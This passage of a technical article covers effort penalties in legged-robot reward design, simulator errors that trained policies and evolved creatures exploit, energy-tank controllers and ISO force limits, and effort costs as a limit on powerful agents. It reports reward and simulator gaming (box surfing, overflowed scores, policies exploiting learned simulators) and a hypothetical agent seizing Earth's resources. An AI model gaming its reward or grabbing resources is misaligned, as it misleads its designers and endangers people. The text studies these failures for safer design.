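Here $t_{\text{air},k}$ is how long the foot was off the ground. With the half-second threshold in Rudin and colleagues' reward, a foot that lands after 0.2 seconds in the air loses 0.3 points before weighting, but a foot that stays on the ground loses nothing because it never lands. The rule encourages long steps, but dragging a foot can score better than taking short steps.

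A symmetry rule can also go wrong. When Peri and colleagues added a mirror term to encourage the robot's left and right sides to move alike, the robot learned to hop, which satisfies the rule because both sides move together.

Peri and colleagues then turned to imitating the Go2's factory controller. Recordings of the robot walking and standing under that controller specify much of the gait that the other terms had described badly, but imitating them leaves the robot less freedom to find a lower-energy gait of its own.

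Imitation didn't replace the effort penalty either. The Go2 policy with the imitation reward but no torque penalty took dangerously large jumps. The reward still included terms for air time, tilt and vertical movement. Peri and colleagues suggest extending PEGrad to a list of objectives in order of priority, but someone would still have to choose and rank them.

Another way to discourage foot-dragging is to train the robot on uneven ground, where dragging its feet doesn't work. Fu and colleagues' robot learned to take higher steps this way, though those steps probably use some extra energy on a smooth floor. Uneven ground doesn't always prevent dragging. Rudin and colleagues' robots trained on stairs and rough ground and were rewarded for the time their feet spent in the air, but they still often dragged a leg.

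### When a language model writes the reward

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for training a Unitree Go1 to run at 2 meters per second. GPT-4 proposed several rewards, and DrEureka trained a policy with each one and scored it in simulation. GPT-4 then used the results to write better rewards.

Ma and colleagues warn that such a search tends to drop terms like torque penalties, because a robot can often score higher in simulation by overworking its motors. They therefore added what they call safety instructions to the prompt, and compared the result with a reward that GPT-4 wrote without them:

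| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instructions | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without safety instructions | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |

Without the instructions, the simulated robot ran with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

The reward that produced this gait had terms for speed, smooth commands and body rotation, but no effort penalty. A reward that leaves out posture can therefore be enough to cause dragging, and an effort penalty may not be the cause in every dragging robot trained with one.

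The reward written with the instructions doesn't charge for torque or energy either. It multiplies five factors:

$$r = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|h-0.34|}\; e^{-5g}\; \ell\; e^{-0.1\,\|\Delta a\|}$$

Here $h$ is body height in meters, $g$ measures how far the body tilts, and $\Delta a$ is the change in the command. The factor $\ell$ is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. The product can never be negative, so the robot can't gain by ending the episode early, and the reward needs no survival bonus. Standing still in the right posture earns at most 14 percent of the full reward. Because the factors multiply, a robot that drags its hip also earns less for speed.

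A robot can also rest a joint against its mechanical stop, which holds weight without any motor torque. The joint-limit factor addresses this by canceling the whole reward for any step in which even one joint is past its limit. The human-written reward that Ma and colleagues used for comparison is milder, subtracting an amount that grows with the distance past the limit. Either rule discourages leaning on a stop only if the limit in the code lies slightly inside the physical stop. This margin removes part of the robot's range of motion, including positions it could have used safely.

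The safety instructions largely described the desired gait: the robot should keep its body level and near a height of 0.34 meters, move its legs smoothly, change commands as little as possible and avoid its joint limits. So people still specified the posture, while GPT-4 turned the description into formulas and chose the weight of each part. The prompt also mentioned, unlike the shorter one, that the policy would run on a real robot. Ma and colleagues compared only the final reward from each prompt, so their test can't show which of these instructions kept the robot off its hip.

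## Simulator errors that make movement look cheap

Errors in a simulator's physics can make a simulated robot appear to save energy in ways that no real robot could. The simulator may create energy from nothing, leave out a limit on the motors, or record less effort than the movement takes. Training then favors the movements that trigger these errors.

### How a time step creates energy

The simplest way to calculate a time step of length $h$, called explicit Euler, treats speed and acceleration as constant until the step ends. For a weight on a spring without friction, it gives

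$$x_{\text{new}} = x + h\,v \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v - h\,\omega^2 x$$

where $x$ is the distance from the rest position, $v$ is the speed, and $\omega$ sets how fast the weight swings back and forth. On a graph of $\omega x$ against $v$, the true motion follows a circle, and the square of the circle's radius is proportional to the energy $E$. Explicit Euler moves along a tangent to the circle, so every step ends slightly outside it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the energy after each step is

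$$E_{\text{new}} = E\,\big(1 + (\omega h)^2\big)$$

Suppose $\omega$ is 50 radians per second, or about eight swings a second, and the time step is 0.0025 seconds, as in the A1's simulator. The energy then grows by about 1.6 percent per step. After 400 steps, or one second, it has grown nearly 500-fold. With half the time step, it would still grow about 23-fold over the same second.

The energy growth per step increases with the square of $\omega$, so fast vibrations gain the most, and small, light parts can vibrate fastest. At 200 radians per second, the energy grows by 25 percent per step.

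With explicit Euler, an undamped spring soon gains enough energy to make the error obvious, but damping can hide it. If a damper should remove 9.5 percent of the oscillator's energy in each step, the simulated oscillator loses only about 8.4 percent. The motion still dies down and looks normal, but the robot needs less work to keep it going than it would in reality.

Other methods avoid this growth. The table shows what they do to the same oscillator, without damping, when it starts from rest.

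| Method | Difference from explicit Euler | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | – | About 494 times as much |
| Semi-implicit Euler | Uses the new speed to update the position | Within about 7 percent, with no steady growth |
| Implicit Euler | Also uses the acceleration at the end of the step | About 1/494 as much |
| Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | Combines four estimates of the motion in each step | About 0.002 percent less |

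Implicit Euler has the opposite error. It makes swinging movements look expensive, which could lead training to reject an efficient gait.

Current simulators rarely use explicit Euler. MuJoCo, a widely used robot simulator, leaves it out because the semi-implicit version is strictly better, according to the *Computation* chapter of its manual. DART, another simulator, uses a semi-implicit method by default, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*.

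These methods can still create energy in more complicated systems. According to MuJoCo's documentation, an example pendulum with several moving parts quickly becomes unstable under two of the simulator's four methods, including the one recommended for most models. Runge-Kutta conserves the pendulum's energy well, but it can be less stable than the implicit methods when there are large forces that depend on speed, such as strong damping.

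### The ground's push and motors without limits

Contact with the ground can add energy too. A foot that moves down at 2 meters per second travels 5 millimeters in a step of 0.0025 seconds, so it can start the step just above the floor and end it 5 millimeters below the surface. The simulator then has to push the overlapping bodies apart. In the simplest version, the floor acts like a spring with stiffness $k$. At a depth $d$, the spring holds an energy of

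$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,d^2$$

With a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per meter, a contact spring compressed by 5 millimeters stores 0.25 joules. On a real springy floor, the foot would lose that much energy while compressing the surface. The simulated foot reached that depth without slowing down, so when the spring pushes it back out, the foot gains energy it never lost.

The energy gained depends on timing, because a foot that ends a time step exactly at the surface gains none. A policy can therefore earn more reward by timing its landings to gain energy. If four feet each gained 0.25 joules ten times a second, the floor would supply 10 watts, about a quarter of the joint power in the A1's trot. Halving the time step halves the depth to which the foot penetrates the floor and cuts this energy to a quarter, and damping at the contact removes some of the rest.

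Errors in the motor model create no energy, but they let the simulated motor do work that the real one couldn't. A turning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so the torque it can produce falls as its speed rises. If Tytan's hip behaves like a simple direct-current motor on a 48-volt supply, it can exert up to 48 newton-meters at 10 radians per second but only about 5.5 at 14.

A simulator with a fixed limit of 48 newton-meters would let the hip deliver about 670 watts at 14 radians per second, whereas the real hip could deliver about 78. A torque penalty would be no larger for this impossible movement than for holding the same torque at rest. A penalty on joint power would apply to all 670 watts.

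Simulated motors don't overheat unless the designer adds a temperature model. For most of MuJoCo's actuators, the force $p$ is

$$p = a\,u + b_0 + b_1\,l + b_2\,\dot l$$

where $u$ is the command, $l$ is the actuator's position, and the other letters are constants. The last term can make the force fall with speed, but none of the terms represents temperature. Designers can add their own formula. Without one, a simulated motor can go on exerting a torque that would overheat a real motor within minutes.

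### Evolved creatures that moved on false energy

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of programs that evolved unexpected solutions. Each generation, such programs keep the highest-scoring designs and make altered copies of them.

In the early 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures built from connected blocks. His simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movements, but some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the errors added up and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. This is consistent with the formula for explicit Euler, in which fast vibrations gain the most energy.

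Creatures that Sims evolved for jumping exploited a different error. When they knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way, the collision code threw them into the air. After Sims corrected the errors, creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes later attempts to repeat Sims's work on ordinary computers, also warns of deficiencies in ready-made physics software.

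Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. Creatures evolved with only a few cells, and their time steps became so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Because a creature's body determined its time step, evolution could make the error larger. To prevent this, Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step.

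Energy can also enter a simulation through bad accounting, even if the mechanics are right. In Polyworld, a simulated world that Larry Yaeger built in the early 1990s, organisms used energy to live and gained it by eating. In early versions, parents did not have to give any energy to their offspring, so every birth added energy to the world. Some organisms evolved to stay close to their parents and offspring, mate with them, fight them and eat the dead. Yaeger called them "indolent cannibals". They became rare once parents had to supply the energy for each birth.

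Yaeger concluded that the main benefit of this behavior was having mates nearby rather than free food. The same behavior still evolved when he removed the food that dead organisms left behind.

A simulated robot can lower its energy penalty by using any source of work that the penalty formula leaves out. For example, the tilted gravity in Choi and colleagues' humanoid training supplied about 29 watts at a walking speed of 1 meter per second, so the motors didn't have to provide that power.

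### False physics in reinforcement learning

Agents trained with reinforcement learning also find such errors. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case among 26 accounts from machine learning.

In the first version, the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After Baker's team enclosed the area, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when its feet were off the ground. A person standing on a box can't move it this way. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the wall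 and the seekers could no longer use them.

*AI Finds A Way* also describes how Batra and colleagues looked for as many different gaits as possible in a simulated humanoid, so they removed the rule that ended an episode when the robot's body sank too low. The robot fell over at once and used its hips to slide forward, with its feet almost never touching the ground. The account doesn't identify an error in the physics. Whether a real robot could move this way would depend on friction and on how much wear its hips could take.

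A learned simulator, a neural network trained to predict what happens next, can be wrong in less obvious ways. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy for the video game Doom entirely inside such a network. The policy learned to move in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from firing and even made fireballs vanish as they formed, which doesn't happen in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy can reach situations unlike those in the network's training data, where its predictions are wrong.

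Ordinary neural networks aren't constrained to conserve energy in their predictions, so learned simulators for robots carry the same risk. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested learned simulators for the ANYmal D by training walking policies in several of them and then running the policies in a conventional physics model. Policies from every simulator trained from scratch for the study fell or stood still. Only the original published simulator and lightly altered copies of it produced policies that walked.

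More accurate short-term predictions did not reliably identify the better simulators. In a test of 19 simulators, ranking them by prediction error one and eight steps ahead put them partly in reverse order, although the audit's results were not enough to determine whether any of its checks predicts policy quality. These failures show that a policy can do well in a learned simulator and badly elsewhere, but not that false energy was the cause.

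### More speed or a lower charge

Errors in simulated physics can increase a policy's reward in two ways. They can improve the result, as when Sims's swimmers went faster, or they can reduce the effort that the penalty formula records. Nearly all the recorded cases involving moving bodies are of the first kind, in which the creatures or agents moved faster, jumped higher or won more games.

The energy balance of a stride shows how the same error can produce either benefit. Without the error, the signed work of the motors equals the mechanical loss $L$. If the simulator creates energy $G$ in each stride, the balance becomes

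$$\int_0^T \sum_j \tau_j \dot q_j \, dt = L - G$$

If a stride loses 40 joules and the simulator creates 10, the motors need to supply only 30. The policy can use the extra 10 joules to move the robot faster or, if the robot already moves at the commanded speed, to reduce the work its motors do.

Without an effort cost, saving work earns nothing. In the A1's reward, a robot that already moves at 0.9 meters per second has no reason to look for false energy. The penalty of 0.04 points per watt gives it one, as these invented examples show:

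| Behavior in the simulator | Metered power | Reward without effort cost | Reward with effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trot at 0.9 m/s | 40 W | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Same trot, with 10 W of false power | 30 W | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Vibrating slide at 0.9 m/s | 10 W | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| Standing still, braking 50 W of false power | −50 W | 0 | 2.0 |

The case in the last row is possible only when the energy penalty uses signed joint power, which rewards the robot when a motor brakes a leg that the ground keeps pushing upward.

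An effort penalty also strengthens the incentive to gain speed from energy that simulator errors create. A robot that runs without exploiting errors is penalized for every increase in power, while one that slides along on ground corrections gains speed with little penalty. However, triggering an error can itself take effort. If a leg's motor drives at 30 watts half the time and brakes at 30 watts the other half, a penalty on absolute power counts 30 watts on average, even if the leg gains no net energy. An effort penalty therefore discourages exploits that need hard twitching and encourages those that need little work. It may remove some errors from the final gait, as it removed the A1's frantic foot tapping.

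The clearest cases of misleadingly low penalties come from outside robotics. In 1997, Feldt evolved programs to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favored low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Some programs produced a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. In another project that Lehman and colleagues describe, Punch and several physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. It put all the atoms at the same point, where the energy formula gave a very low and physically impossible value. A third program, which repaired software under a limit on computing time, produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping used no computing time.

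For robots, the best evidence is the mismatch between predicted and measured savings in Nai and colleagues' tests on the Go1. That error was in the formula for effort and doesn't prove that the simulator created energy.

None of these studies trained the same robot with and without an effort penalty and counted how often it exploited simulator errors. The claim that the penalty makes robots more likely to exploit these errors therefore rests on the structure of the reward and a few related cases. The collections can't show how common the problem is either, because their editors chose accounts that were surprising. Lehman and colleagues selected 32 of 90 submissions.

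Simulator errors that make energy use look falsely low may also be more common than the few known cases suggest, because they can be hard to notice. A creature that shoots across the floor looks wrong on video, but a robot can walk normally while the simulator supplies a tenth of its energy, and a designer who hoped for a 10 percent saving may see no reason to investigate.

### Checks for false savings

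The most direct check inside a simulator is an energy audit. At each physics step, the program records the work of the motors and the robot's mechanical energy, including any energy stored in springs. If nothing else does work on the robot, its energy can't rise by more than the motors supply:

$$\Delta E \le W_{\text{motors}}$$

Any energy above that came from the simulator. In a simpler version of this test, the designer switches off the motors, drops the robot and checks that its total energy never rises.

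An energy audit checks that a robot doesn't gain more energy than its motors supply, but it can miss energy the simulator creates if the robot loses more than that amount. Suppose a robot loses 40 joules in a stride, while its motors supply 30 and the simulator creates 10. The robot's energy doesn't change, so the stride passes the audit. To find the extra 10 joules, the designer has to calculate the losses at the feet and joints separately. Simulated motors without speed or heat limits also pass, because the audit includes work that real motors couldn't do.

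A copy of MuJoCo's pendulum model on Hugging Face turns on energy recording but turns off contacts and other constraints. A test with this model can show whether the time-stepping method conserves energy, but it can't show energy errors caused by a foot's contact with the ground.

Designers can also rerun the finished policy with a smaller time step, keeping the policy and joint controller at their original rates so that they test the same controller. If the average effort rises sharply, the original low effort probably depended on the time step. This check would probably have exposed the errors behind Sims's swimmers and Cheney's drifting creatures. It would miss a motor without limits, a source of work that the penalty leaves out, or an incorrect power formula, because these errors are the same at every step size.

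Testing in a second simulator, with different rules for contact and time steps, can reveal more of these errors. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trained policies for the humanoid TOCABI in IsaacGym, then tested them in MuJoCo and on the real robot. For an effort penalty, the comparison has to include energy use, because a policy may walk well in both simulators but save energy in only one. For example, Huang and colleagues' energy-capped humanoid slightly exceeded its cap in another simulator.

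Two simulators may share the same mistake, especially if both use the same motor model. The second simulator may also not be fully independent. The ANYmal audit built its own physics model and chose the values of four constants, including friction, from 108 combinations. It also required the original published policy to walk in that model, which made the model a weaker test of that policy than of the others. According to the audit, testing in this model is not a substitute for testing on hardware.

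Randomizing the physics helps only if the changes affect the error. Changing the robot's load or the floor's friction doesn't change the time-stepping method, so a policy can gain false energy in every version. A designer who suspects the ground correction can vary the contact stiffness, the damping and the time step. Some motor behavior also can't be reproduced by changing the simulator's existing parameters, so the TOCABI study uses neural networks to add disturbances to the joint torques during training.

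Measuring a real robot's battery power is the strongest check on simulated energy use, because a real robot can't gain energy from simulator errors. These tests are slow, so teams run them on only a few finished policies, and they sometimes leave out policies that look dangerous. The tests also can't reveal a better gait that training rejected because the simulator overestimated its energy use.

Test conditions may also hide problems. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, notes that researchers often arrange the real environment to resemble the simulated one and closely supervise a single trial. A robot that passes under these conditions may still fail on a different floor.

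Even measurements on real hardware can mislead if they are too short. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved a physical circuit to produce a steady electrical rhythm. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by picking up radio signals from nearby computers. The signals fluctuated, but they looked steady during the 2 milliseconds of each measurement. Similarly, a walk of a few meters is too short to test effort well, because it ends long before a motor like the one in Ségas and colleagues' Go2 would overheat.

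## Limits on force and energy around people

An effort penalty lowers the total energy or torque a robot uses over an episode, but this does not necessarily make the robot safe to stand next to. Injury depends on what happens in a fraction of a second: how fast the robot is moving when it touches someone, how much mass is behind the contact, and how hard it presses afterward.

Suppose a robot arm has an effective mass of 5 kilograms at the point of contact. It has to travel 0.8 meters, either in one swing or in four short moves with a stop after each. It speeds up over the first half of each move and brakes over the second, both with a force of 16 newtons. In the last row, the arm hits a person's chest at top speed.

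| | One swing | Four short moves |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 s | 2 s |
| Total driving work | 6.4 J | 6.4 J |
| Squared force, added up over time | 256 N²·s | 512 N²·s |
| Top speed | 1.6 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| Highest kinetic energy | 6.4 J | 1.6 J |
| Peak force on the chest | 533 N | 267 N |

A penalty on joint power is the same for the swing and the short moves, although the swing would hit twice as hard. A penalty on squared torque is lower for the swing, because the short moves apply the same force for twice as long.

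Policies can learn to touch people lightly if training targets contact force itself. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) trained a humanoid to yield with its upper body and to stay within a force limit that changes with the task, such as 5 newtons for a handshake. The trained policy produced lower peak contact forces than the comparison policies. Huang and colleagues' push tests on BRUCE did not measure these forces.

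### Permitted force and speed

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets force limits for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the ISO standard for industrial robot systems, includes these limits unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The revision also classifies applications, rather than robots, as collaborative, since the same arm might hold a sponge or a knife.

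The limits are based largely on pain thresholds. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a measuring device against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. Pain usually starts before injury, so the limits leave a margin. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification permits twice the force, except on the head and face.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a mass $m_H$ behind a spring of stiffness $k$. A robot with effective mass $m_R$ hits it at speed $v$. When the spring is most compressed, both masses move at the same speed, and the kinetic energy they have lost is in the spring:

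$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mu\,v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

Solving for speed gives the limit:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu\,k}}$$

For the chest, the specification gives a permitted force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimeter and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. It estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so an unloaded arm with 10 kilograms of moving parts has an effective mass of 5 kilograms. The combined mass $\mu$ is 4.44 kilograms, and each meter per second of speed produces 333 newtons of contact force. The arm may move at up to 0.42 meters per second where contact could be sustained, and up to 0.84 where it would be brief. At the higher speed, the chest absorbs 1.57 joules, about the energy of a liter of water falling 16 centimeters. The four short moves in the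 example stay just within this limit, and the single swing is almost twice the limit.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the values for other body parts. The last two columns show the results of applying these values to the same 5-kilogram arm.

| Body part | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit, brief contact | Speed limit, body part pinned |
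|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.16 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.84 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| Hand or finger | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.40 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

A free hand is so light that the robot mostly knocks it aside. A hand lying on a table can't move away, so it absorbs all the energy, and the safe speed falls to a sixth of that for a free hand. The last column follows Zanella and colleagues, who treat a pinned body part as infinitely heavy. They think ISO/TS 15066 may underestimate the danger because it lowers the permitted force for lasting contact but does not change the body part's mass.

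A robot that can't tell what it might hit has to move slowly enough to be safe in the worst case. For the Franka Panda, a common research arm, Zanella and colleagues calculated an average speed limit of 1.55 meters per second for brief contact with the chest. The limit drops to about 0.10 meters per second if the robot might hit a pinned face. Pressure has separate limits, so a pointed tool lowers the permitted speed further.

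This calculation does not include energy use over a task. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robots themselves, also sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed, according to IDEC, a maker of industrial safety equipment.

### Walking robots that can fall

A walking robot can hurt someone by falling, without using its motors, and an effort penalty would not count the energy of the fall. If an 80-kilogram humanoid collapses and its center of mass drops by half a meter, gravity releases about 392 joules, 250 times the chest limit, though only part of that would reach a person underneath.

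*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. The most common were falls onto a person (18 events), followed by blows from an arm or torso (15). These counts describe only the collected events, so they can't show how often such accidents happen. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that humanoid makers are not aware of their robots seriously hurting or killing anyone.

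No finished ISO safety standard covers industrial robots that have to balance actively. ISO is working on one, ISO 25785-1, which was at the committee-draft stage in mid-2026. The draft covers robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that bar the public or restrict public access. Mint gives mid-2028 as the expected publication date. IEEE (2025) warned that without a shared way to classify humanoids, standards bodies might issue conflicting requirements.

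Manufacturers have their own ways of reducing the danger from falls. Neura Robotics says that its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault, such as a knee that stops responding, and collapses onto itself if it can't. Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes near (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*), which leaves it less far to fall.

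### How an energy tank works

An energy tank limits a robot's energy while the robot is working. The tank is a number that the controller reduces whenever the motors speed the robot up. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, use one to keep an arm's kinetic energy $H$ below a limit $H_{\max}$.

At the start, the controller fills the tank $T$ with the difference between the limit and the arm's current kinetic energy. It then repeats four steps, a thousand times a second in their simulation:

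1. The planner or policy asks for a force $F$.
2. The controller calculates the work this force would do in the next time step, $F\,v\,\Delta t$.
3. If the tank holds enough, the controller applies the full force and subtracts the work. If not, it scales the force down until the tank can cover it.
4. If the force brakes the arm, the work is negative, and the controller adds that amount back to the tank.

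Whatever leaves the tank becomes kinetic energy, and braking puts it back, so

$$H + T = H_{\max}$$

The tank can't fall below zero, so the kinetic energy can't exceed the limit. With a limit of 1.57 joules, the 5-kilogram arm has 0.67 joules left in the tank when it reaches 0.6 meters per second, and none at 0.79. The arm can then coast but not speed up. If a person pushes the arm along, the controller subtracts that work too, and once the tank is empty, the controller adds damping to absorb the push.

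The method requires only forces and speeds, not the arm's mass. In Benzi and colleagues' simulation, the arm moved faster than the ISO speed limit while obeying the energy limit, which they take as a sign that the speed limit is too cautious. Their comparison exaggerates the difference between the limits because the energy limit of 1.6 joules corresponds to the doubled force for brief contact, while the speed limit of 0.29 meters per second corresponds to the ordinary force.

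Many designers use tanks for a different purpose, to guarantee passivity. A passive controller can't put out more energy than it has stored or received, which keeps the robot stable when it touches unknown objects. Zanella and colleagues warn that a passive controller isn't necessarily safe. A controller with 100 joules in its tank is passive, yet it could release all of that energy at once and accelerate the 5-kilogram arm to 6.3 meters per second. The tank therefore has to be small, and the controller also has to limit power, the rate at which energy leaves the tank.

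An energy tank also doesn't limit steady pressure. An arm that has pinned someone against a wall can keep pressing without moving, and because a force without movement does no work, this draws no energy from the tank.

Tanks can also perform poorly in practice. In *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026), a tank-based controller exceeded its energy bound by 1.17 joules during an impact test, and the arm moved fast and chattered. The paper proposes a rival method, so the tank it tested may not have been the best possible version.

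### Combining a tank with a learned policy

In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) trained a Franka Panda arm to find its way through a maze by touch alone. The policy chose small movements and how stiffly the arm followed them. The energy tank accounted for the work done by the virtual spring that pulled the hand toward its target.

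Every policy had a force limit of 40 newtons during training, and some had energy limits as well. Breaking any limit ended the episode. The table shows how often the trained policies reached the exit in simulation, with the same limits as in training but without a tank controlling the arm.

| Energy limits in training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 8 J in total | 99.3% |
| 4 J in total | 91.3% |
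| 8 J in total and 0.7 W at any moment | 62% |

The last figure is unreliable, since success varied by about 40 percentage points between training runs.

The team then tested all the policies under common limits of 6 joules and 0.5 watts. The policy trained without energy limits consistently broke the power limit. The same policy succeeded in simulation when a tank scaled its commands down, because breaking a limit counted as failure and the tank made it impossible to break the energy limits. Training with energy limits had a separate benefit: with the tank in place, the policy trained on 4 joules used its supply more slowly than the one trained without limits.

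On the real arm, each policy ran three times with the tank active. The three policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine runs. The one trained without them failed once, when it pushed too hard at a turn in the maze, though it stayed within its energy limits. One failure proves little about the training, because if all four policies were equally good, a single failure would have a one in four chance of falling on this one. The failure does show that a robot can exceed a force limit while staying within an energy limit.

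Zhang and colleagues left the energy tank off during training because it corrects wasteful commands before they take effect, so the policy would never learn that they were wasteful.

### What each kind of limit guarantees

| Method | Guarantee | In situations unlike training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | None, because a large enough task reward can outweigh any effort | Effort can rise as far as the motors allow |
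| Cap in training | Average effort close to the cap, if training succeeds | Nothing enforces the cap |
| Limit at run time | The limit holds at every step, if the measurements are right | The limit still holds, but the robot may fail at its task |

After training, a penalty or cap affects the robot only through what the policy has learned. Bohez and colleagues' simulated Minitaur more than doubled its power when they commanded a speed slightly above its training range. A separate program, called a safety filter, can instead enforce a limit at run time by checking each command, whatever policy produced it. Ideally, the filter changes the command as little as possible while keeping the robot within the limit.

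The filter's guarantee covers only the quantity it measures, and a wrong speed reading or a person's hand in an unexpected place can void that guarantee. The filter also can't correct a policy that relies on forbidden bursts of force. The policy will keep commanding them, and the filter will keep cutting them short. That is a good reason to train the policy to need little energy and also enforce the limit separately.

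### When a strict limit causes harm

Some of the safest actions a robot can take require a short burst of high power. To stop the 5-kilogram arm from 1.6 meters per second within 5 centimeters, the motors must brake with 128 newtons and initially absorb 205 watts. If the controller limits power to 50 watts for braking as well as driving, the arm needs about 14 centimeters to stop, so a person standing 10 centimeters away in its path would be safer without the limit.

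The tank in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) has this weakness on paper. It scales each command by a factor

$$\gamma \le \min\left(\frac{P_{\max}}{p},\; \frac{E}{p\,\Delta t}\right)$$

where $E$ is the energy left and $p$ is the absolute power of the command. Braking therefore drains the tank instead of refilling it. Once the tank is empty, $\gamma$ is zero, and the formula blocks a braking command along with every other. Benzi and colleagues' version avoids this because braking adds to the store.

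An arm holding 10 kilograms still at half a meter from its shoulder does no work, so an energy tank does not restrict it. But the arm needs 49 newton-meters of torque, and a torque limit below that would make it drop the load. Tanks can also weaken an arm's hold. In a test in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (2026), which promotes a competing method, a tank ran empty after about 15 seconds, and the arm could no longer be as stiff as the task required.

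A small tank is hardly usable for walking robots. Walking needs a continuous supply of energy (*Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, 2023), because every stride loses some. The A1 uses roughly 40 watts when trotting, which would empty a 1.57-joule tank in 0.04 seconds. A tank also doesn't prevent a fall from releasing energy, since that energy comes from gravity.

Regaining balance needs even more freedom. BRUCE's cap of 60 joules applied to a whole 24-second episode, so the robot could use 10 joules in half a second to catch itself and still meet the cap by using less energy during the rest of the episode. A limit of 2.5 watts at every instant, the same average, would rule out that recovery. But the whole-episode cap would also allow a 10-joule blow from an arm, more than six times what the chest limit permits.

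A designer can ease this conflict by limiting the arms strictly, leaving the legs enough power to recover, and never restricting braking. The robot can still fall, and cutting its power, the usual emergency response for a fixed arm, could make it fall. Papers such as *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) now treat stopping a humanoid safely as a separate problem. Until there is a reliable solution, people are safest staying out of the area where a heavy walking robot could land.

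## Effort costs as a limit on goal-directed agents

A run-time limit can restrict how hard a robot pushes, but not the goals it pursues. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) warn that ordinary goals can become dangerous when a very powerful system pursues them. An artificial agent built to make paperclips could make more of them by taking over the Earth's resources. That would take enormous effort, so an agent penalized for effort would have a reason to stop after a few paperclips.

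### Doing the task and no more

A careful version of this idea applies the success floor from robot training to agents that may plan far ahead and act through more than their own joints. The agent considers only plans that have at least a set probability of completing the task, and chooses the one with the lowest expected effort cost.

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, helps explain why the agent needs both a success threshold and effort minimization. Suppose the agent has to paint one car pink and maximizes its chance of success. It will prefer a plan with a 99.99 percent chance to one with 99.9 percent. If every plan has a slightly better alternative that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule), the agent scores highest by using all the energy it can reach. If it only needs a 95 percent chance, it no longer has to choose an extreme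 plan, but it still can, because a plan with a 99.999999 percent chance also meets the threshold. Minimizing effort rules that plan out unless it takes the least effort of the plans that meet the threshold.

The goal itself also has to be limited. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* discusses goals that an agent can't keep fulfilling better by using more effort. Every part of the agent must be limited in the same way, since a part that improved memory efficiency as far as possible would bring back the problem of open-ended effort.

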